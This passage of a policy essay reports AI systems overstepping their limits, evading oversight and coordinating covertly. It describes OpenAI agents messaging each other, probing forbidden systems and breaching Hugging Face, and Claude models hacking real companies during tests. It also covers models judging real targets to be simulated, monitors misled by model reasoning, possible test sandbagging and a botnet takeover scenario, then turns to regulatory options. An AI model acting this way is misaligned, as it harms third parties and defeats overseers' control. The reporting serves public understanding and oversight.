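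OpenAI's own investigation fills some of these gaps. It found that agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. The messages, and attempts to probe forbidden parts of their surroundings, became more common over one of the training runs that led to the model. OpenAI thinks that training may have rewarded the probing. If so, the attack was not a freak accident, and other developers that train models in similar ways could have the same problem.

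### Similar break-ins at other companies

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. It found a fourth in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million records from a much wider range of work and found nothing else as serious.

In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the situation from earlier points, the model usually continued. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude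 model worked alone and kept to its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything.

In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. A Meta spokesperson said the model had behaved much like other companies' models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May (Willison).

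In all these cases, the models were taking hacking tests without some or all of the safeguards that protect released models. One contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models got out. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular was also involved in Anthropic's incidents and in some of OpenAI's. Its test systems were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a setup error left them connected. Because Irregular was involved at all four companies, its testing is the first thing to fix, and the cases are weaker evidence about AI developers in general than they seem.

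The contractor's mistake doesn't explain every incident. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the errors that gave Meta's and Anthropic's models internet access from the Hugging Face case, where an OpenAI agent got out on its own through an unknown flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the institute deliberately gave it internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

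Anthropic's incidents and controlled tests also give very different impressions of the same danger. The first three incidents involved six of about 141,000 test runs, or one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, the model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Break-ins were rare mainly because the models rarely got the chance. The 80% figure will matter more as companies give more agents access to the internet.

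Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful about 30% of the time in the same simulation. This is some evidence that developers can reduce the problem themselves. But both models correctly described their surroundings as simulated before they did any harm, so nobody knows whether they would have behaved better or worse with a real target.

### What criminals have done with AI

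Officials who worry about misuse want to know whether AI has made attacks more common or more damaging. In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working attack on a previously unknown flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The flaw let attackers bypass the second login step of a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use the attack on a large scale, but their own errors probably hindered them, and the tool's maker has since fixed the flaw.

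A single case can't show whether attacks have become more common. Counting software flaws doesn't settle the question either, even though AI can now find them, because attackers have long exploited only a small share of recorded flaws. A sharp rise in the count may be good news, since the software's maker usually learns about a recorded flaw and can fix it.

But a small share of a larger total can still mean more attacks. In an invented example, the number of flaws recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. If attackers exploit 1% of them both times, the number exploited rises from 500 to 1,000. Attackers may also exploit some of the newest flaws later, and no count includes attacks that nobody noticed.

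Restrictions on AI can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the July attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked them because their requests contained real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. A rule that made every developer tighten such safeguards could protect some victims but slow others' response to attacks, unless it also made an exception for defenders.

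### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

Models have scored alarmingly well on written tests for some time. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues compared models with expert virologists on difficult practical questions about laboratory work. The virologists could use the internet and got an average of 22% right on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 got 44%.

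Laboratory evidence is more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of harmless tasks using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks take similar skills to producing a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference of one person.

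The trial is good evidence that a high score on a written test doesn't translate directly into skill in the lab, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the trial could not rule out a doubling. It also tested the models of mid-2025, which were much less capable than today's. Even so, officials who want to restrict a model because of biological risk should ask for a trial like this one rather than rely on written scores alone.

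### Could the next swarm do catastrophic damage?

The damage so far would not by itself justify slowing down a whole industry, so the case for strong intervention depends on the harm AI could do in the future. Amodei argues that a swarm as misaligned as the one in July but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a possibility, not a prediction.

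The forecast depends on at least five assumptions.

**Capabilities keep growing quickly.** The agents would have to get much better at breaking into many kinds of well-defended systems. Recent progress makes this the easiest assumption to accept, though AI has performed better on benchmarks than in real workplaces.

**Misalignment doesn't improve.** Developers are working on the faults the incidents exposed, and Anthropic's newer models did better in its simulation. But Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that Mythos 5 was capable of such behavior, and the next fault may be one developers haven't seen before.

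**Developers do not always stop misbehaving agents promptly.** In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the company did not begin stopping the test runs until July 19. Companies have improved their monitoring since then. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior in its own incidents. However, some of its other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated.

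The investigators describe nothing close to a swarm that could survive on its own. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers. When many of their runs ended on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. A lasting botnet would need agents that could keep working after their developer had shut them down, for example by running copies of the model on stolen computers.

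**Defenders don't keep up.** Attackers need only one way in, but companies can use the same models to find and close the gaps first.

The expected damage depends heavily on how likely these assumptions are, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, they will all be true about 3% of the time, and the expected damage from a possible $300 billion loss would be about $9 billion. At 80% each, the figures are 33% and $98 billion. The rule in the previous section's example cost $10 billion, so if it worked, it would hardly be worth having in the first case but clearly worth having in the second. In practice, the assumptions are probably linked, because a more capable swarm would be both harder to stop and better able to survive. That would make the chance of them all being true higher than multiplying the separate chances suggests.

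Nobody can measure these chances, so officials have to rely partly on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues asked specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist put it at 3% and the median forecaster at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both groups made their estimates in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the gap may have changed since.

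### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known opposing view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and organizations adopted them slowly. They expect AI to be adopted slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a company will not put an AI system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in less important work, so a system that pursued its goals recklessly would fail early, when it could do little harm.

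Narayanan and Kapoor also think that making models well behaved is only one defence among many, and often not the best. Companies can limit what an AI system can access, monitor it and shut it down. Software makers can use AI to fix flaws before criminals find them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments make society more resilient than restrict who can build powerful models, because they fear such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies. They do support some government action, such as measures that would produce better evidence, including incident reporting.

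The July attack fits parts of this account well. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos sees it mainly as a failure of containment, and argues that the cybersecurity principles of the past three decades still determine the outcome (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*). Properly isolated test systems would have prevented most of the incidents, and Hugging Face detected and removed the intruders. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the companies had not been monitoring their models in real time. On this view, governments might need to enforce ordinary security standards at AI companies, but the incidents would not be a reason to slow research.

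Other parts of the argument fit the July attack badly. In a 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the attack. No customer had adopted it, so slow adoption offered no protection. OpenAI had also seen its agents misbehave less seriously in May, the kind of early failure that is supposed to make a company more careful. But the managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how serious the earlier behavior was. The company repaired the affected system and resumed testing, and within days the agents were exchanging messages again.

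The Trump administration prefers to let companies police themselves, and it can point to how they responded to the incident. OpenAI locked away the model, delayed its largest training runs and is spending more on monitoring. Anthropic searched its records, though no law required it to. Opponents of a slowdown also stress its risks. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and policymakers fear losing the lead to China.

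But these repairs came after the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, even though it had strong commercial reasons to avoid public embarrassment. This failure is evidence against relying on self-interest alone, but it does not yet show that government would have done better. An official who reviewed only finished models before release would never have seen this model, and an inspector inside OpenAI would have had to understand the messages of late May better than the company's own staff did.

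The administration has not consistently left AI companies alone. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reports that the disclosure pushed the administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. It treated the model's demonstrated ability as enough reason to intervene, before anyone had used the model to cause a disaster.

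### Most of the evidence comes from the companies

Developers ran most of the tests described here, kept the records and decided what to publish, and they have a stake in the results. An incident can expose a company to lawsuits and frighten its customers, so it may want to play down the danger. But a story about a frighteningly capable model can also attract attention and investors, or support a call for rules that would burden smaller rivals. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's first announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Because companies have reasons both to understate and to exaggerate the danger, readers can't correct for bias by assuming that the truth is always better, or always worse, than a company reports.

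Anthropic's changing account of its incidents shows how much can depend on a company's own interpretation. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly, and it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the less flattering account, but a policy based on the July one would have addressed the wrong problem.

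Companies also control whether and when the public learns of incidents. Google confirmed its May incidents only in the autumn. A developer that never searches its records will have nothing to disclose and may look safer than Anthropic, which searched 481 million of its own.

Outsiders can check some of this evidence. Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its own and published its account before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, so at least the break-in and its broad outline don't rest on OpenAI's word. The UK's AI Security Institute found its incident in its own tests. METR, however, had to work on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could redact any information that was not public, although Wijk and colleagues state that they note every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that fear of discouraging companies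 from inviting investigators in future affected some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their findings.

METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further than the one with OpenAI. METR has at least eight weeks to study the four Claude incidents, can see records from outside the period in which they happened, and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was voluntary, and a company with something worse to hide might not have signed it.

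## How can rules be written to respond to evidence?

Congress can take years to pass a law, while evidence about AI goes out of date within months. Lawmakers can allow for this by deciding in advance what a developer must do if a danger appears, or by requiring developers to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

### If-then rules

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained the first approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has since joined Anthropic.

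An if-then rule starts with a trigger, a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If a test shows that a model has the capability, the developer must have a specified safeguard, such as protection against jailbreaks and theft. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer must delay releasing the model, or stop developing it, until it is. Without this requirement, a company could fail the test, promise to improve and carry on. Safety frameworks contain voluntary rules of this kind, but Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its own framework in February 2026.

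People who disagree about the danger can still agree on an if-then rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice make a weapon should expect the rule never to take effect. But that person would still have to pay for the tests, and a test can indicate danger when there is none.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator gives every new frontier model a biology test marked out of 100. If a model scores 50 or more, its developer must hold it back until safeguards are ready. Models that could really help a novice score 60 on average, and harmless ones score 40. Luck and the testers' skill also affect the scores, which have a standard deviation of 10 points in each group.

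Model A could help a novice, but it scores 47 because the testers never find the prompts that bring out its skill, so its developer releases it without the extra safeguards. Model B couldn't guide anyone through the laboratory work, but it scores 53 because its training data included many of the answers. Its developer loses three months adding unnecessary protections.

A threshold of 45 would catch A, but it would also hold back many more harmless models like B. A threshold of 55 would let B through, along with more dangerous models. To compare the thresholds, suppose 10 models in every 100 are dangerous, each one the test misses causes $10 billion of damage on average, and each false alarm costs $500 million:

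| Threshold | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Harmless models held back, out of 90 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 45 | $25 billion |
| 45 | 0.7 | 28 | $21 billion |
| 50 | 1.6 | 14 | $23 billion |
| 55 | 3.1 | 6 | $34 billion |
| 60 | 5.0 | 2 | $51 billion |

The cheapest threshold is about 46. If each missed model caused $100 billion of damage, the cheapest threshold would be about 34, and the regulator would hold back 71% of the harmless models. To choose a threshold sensibly, a regulator has to decide, at least roughly, how many needless delays it would accept to prevent one disaster.

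A better test helps much more than a better threshold. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, a threshold of 50 would miss only 0.2 dangerous models and hold back two harmless ones, and the total cost would fall to about $3 billion. A regulator could also use the written test only to decide which models need a slower trial with people in a laboratory. A threshold of 40 would clear half of the harmless models and send nearly all the dangerous ones to the trial. Neither method would catch a model that detected the tests and deliberately underperformed on them.

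### Rules that produce evidence

Regulators can improve a test only if they learn where it went wrong. Incident reports reveal dangers that the test missed, and outside testers can try prompts that a developer's own staff didn't think of. Employees can report that managers ignored a bad result. A published safety framework lets outsiders compare what a developer promised with what it did.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combine these measures differently. The EU column covers the code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models.

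| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Usually more than 10^25 operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Any size, with simpler rules for small companies |
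| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the European Commission and follow it |
| Outside testing | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Required, with exceptions |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
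| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on catastrophic risks, and an anonymous channel inside large companies | No special protection beyond general labor law | A promise not to retaliate |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

Neither state law allows officials to stop a release. The EU's code, by contrast, contains an if-then rule. Each company decides in advance what level of risk it would accept, as with the Seoul promises, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks are higher. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against the companies by fining them or having a model taken off the market. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the AI Act still binds them both.

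#### Early results

SB 53 has been in force the longest. It led companies to publish new documents, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Fortune reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Because SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to write vague ones.

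There is less evidence on incident reporting. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three apply only after someone has been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on whether it fit this fourth kind. Under a broader definition, officials would have learned more but also received many trivial reports. The reports are confidential, and California will publish its first anonymized summary of them in 2027.

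### Federal attempts to override state law

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule.

In 2026, supporters of a federal override of state AI laws offered national rules in return. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, which would require developers to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report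 incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

A single national standard would spare companies from meeting both a 15-day deadline in California and a 72-hour one in New York. But if Congress overrides state laws and then fails to update its own, nobody else can respond to new evidence. States have so far acted faster than Congress, so overriding their laws is worthwhile only if the federal law is strong and some agency can revise it.

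### Amodei's proposals in 2026

Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it was too early for stricter ones. By June 2026, Amodei wanted binding rules because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were already a serious danger to cybersecurity. Anthropic published a framework for such rules at the same time. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

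Under the June proposal, independent evaluators would test these models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Congress should override state safety laws only with a law at least as strong as the framework.

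#### The leaked bill

In October, Politico published a much more cautious draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

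The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which helped organize the July employees' statement, objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as safe. The bill would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

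A court's involvement would stop an administration from blocking a company's model because it disliked the company. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after the government had targeted it. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a model nobody has misused yet. The bill's rigidity is even harder to defend because evidence about AI changes so fast.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. He admitted that the part on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for.

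### Five principles for a federal law

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed five principles that go well beyond the draft. Any federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

First, companies should assess a model's risks every time they begin training it or start using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. A rule that applied only at release would have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. However, a developer about to start training can only guess what the model will be able to do. The developer also has a reason to guess low, so someone else needs to check its assessment.

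Amodei's second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or by organizations they license. The government could block a dangerous model's training, internal use, or release, under a set procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments, because no one can measure these risks well today, but would still rather have the government make those judgments than the companies.

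Third, every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026) finds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that voluntary arrangements lack penalties. A law could supply them, but it would still be hard to find enough qualified evaluators who don't depend on the companies.

The fourth principle would legally require the 60-to-90-day wait before using a new model for AI research, and an agency could lengthen it. This rule needs less evidence than the others because nobody has to show that a model is dangerous, only that it is much more capable than the last one. For the same reason, it would delay harmless models too.

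Anthropic's own experiment with waiting sets a wait of only 14 days per model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, though research would continue with older models in the meantime.

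Fifth, the government should set the pace of frontier AI development. In September, Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh explains that Amodei now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

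Lifland disagrees and prefers a cap on computing power, which is easier to check. A regulator that relied on thresholds today would make many of the errors in the biology example above. A cap avoids those errors by restricting all capabilities research, whether or not it is dangerous. It might be a good temporary rule until the tests improve and thresholds can replace it.

Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a license to train a frontier model, because an agency could stop a training run without showing that a disaster was imminent. That is very different from the October draft bill. OpenAI's essay of the same day also called for limits on capability, but it gave the government no role in enforcing them.

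### Liability after harm

A government can also leave developers free to choose their own safeguards and make them pay if someone gets hurt. Courts usually ask whether the company took reasonable care. This standard adjusts to new evidence without a new law, since a precaution that seemed excessive in 2024 may be the least a careful company would do in 2026.

As of early December 2026, California was testing this approach in court. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI* reports that the state sued on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's account of the attack could help the state, because it shows that staff noticed warning signs weeks before the break-in. OpenAI could argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to cooperate, or that the agents escaped through an unknown flaw.

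The court will rule only after the attack. That is acceptable when the damage is modest, but a lawsuit can't undo a pandemic, and no company could pay for the damage. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth $5 billion to society.

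The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from writing down what it knows. A legal duty to test models and report incidents counters this by creating records that a plaintiff can later use. Liability and these duties are therefore stronger together. Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable even when they comply with safety laws, and that liability alone isn't enough. Mowshowitz, who criticizes Amodei on much else, agrees with both points.

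### How a common duty changes the race

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) links Anthropic's choice of such a short wait to pressure from investors to release models and keep pace with rivals. This is how a company in a collective action problem would behave, since a long wait hurts it much more when its competitors don't wait too.

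If the law required all AI developers to wait, a careful company would no longer lose customers and researchers to a less careful one, and the companies wouldn't need a contract that might violate antitrust law. The legal duty might be enough by itself in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the penalty for breaking it has to be larger than the gain.

Suppose a company could earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model before a required safeguard was ready, and that regulators catch half of all violations. The fine would have to be more than $400 million to make waiting the better choice. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. That may be enough to get a company to publish a report, but it couldn't enforce a slowdown. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

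A legal duty removes the disadvantage of adopting safety measures first only among the companies it covers, so an American law would not solve the problem of competition from Chinese developers. If regulators rarely inspect anyone, a company that obeys the law may still lose ground to one that cheats.

### Cost, obsolescence and entrenchment

SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt smaller companies from most of their requirements, but startups dispute that the revenue cutoff protects them, according to Frazier (2026) in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, worries that high compliance costs and vague safety standards would favor the leading companies. Anthropic's June framework also covers companies that spend heavily on research, since they could train a dangerous model before earning much revenue.

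Frazier warns that legal definitions written for today's models may not fit future ones, and complains that many state laws have no provisions for collecting data on whether they work or for expiring if they don't. Amodei reports a similar problem with Anthropic's own safety policy. When the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, he writes, unimportant ones can easily take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy within weeks, which is faster than legislators can change a law.

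Lawmakers can reduce this problem by writing the goal into law and letting an agency set the numbers. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by requiring a state department to recommend new definitions every year, though these take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Frazier prefers sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless lawmakers renew it. These force lawmakers to look at the evidence again, but a useful protection can disappear because Congress is busy, as happened to the cybersecurity law that lapsed in 2025. A sunset clause makes more sense for a limit on research than for a duty to report incidents, because an unnecessary limit on research does more harm.

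### The federal preference for voluntary measures

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have opposed new binding limits. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks told him to go ahead, since his company was the frontier, and to stop pretending he needed anyone's permission. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Johnson also opposed a moratorium and warned about competition from China. The White House accord that followed relies on the companies to keep their promises.

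Voluntary measures are quick to adopt and easy to revise, which suits a fast-changing technology. But Sacks's reply doesn't address the collective action problem, because even though Anthropic can slow down without permission, it can't make OpenAI slow down too.

Officials have also restricted models without any settled rules. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the restrictions that kept Anthropic's best models off the market in June lasted 20 days. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who had supported Trump's promise to deregulate AI called this improvised crackdown worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. With an if-then rule, they would at least have known beforehand which test result would lead to a restriction and how to get it lifted.

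Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the Congress that meets in January 2027, according to Parekh. To become law, it will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. State laws need neither, and New York's takes effect that same month.
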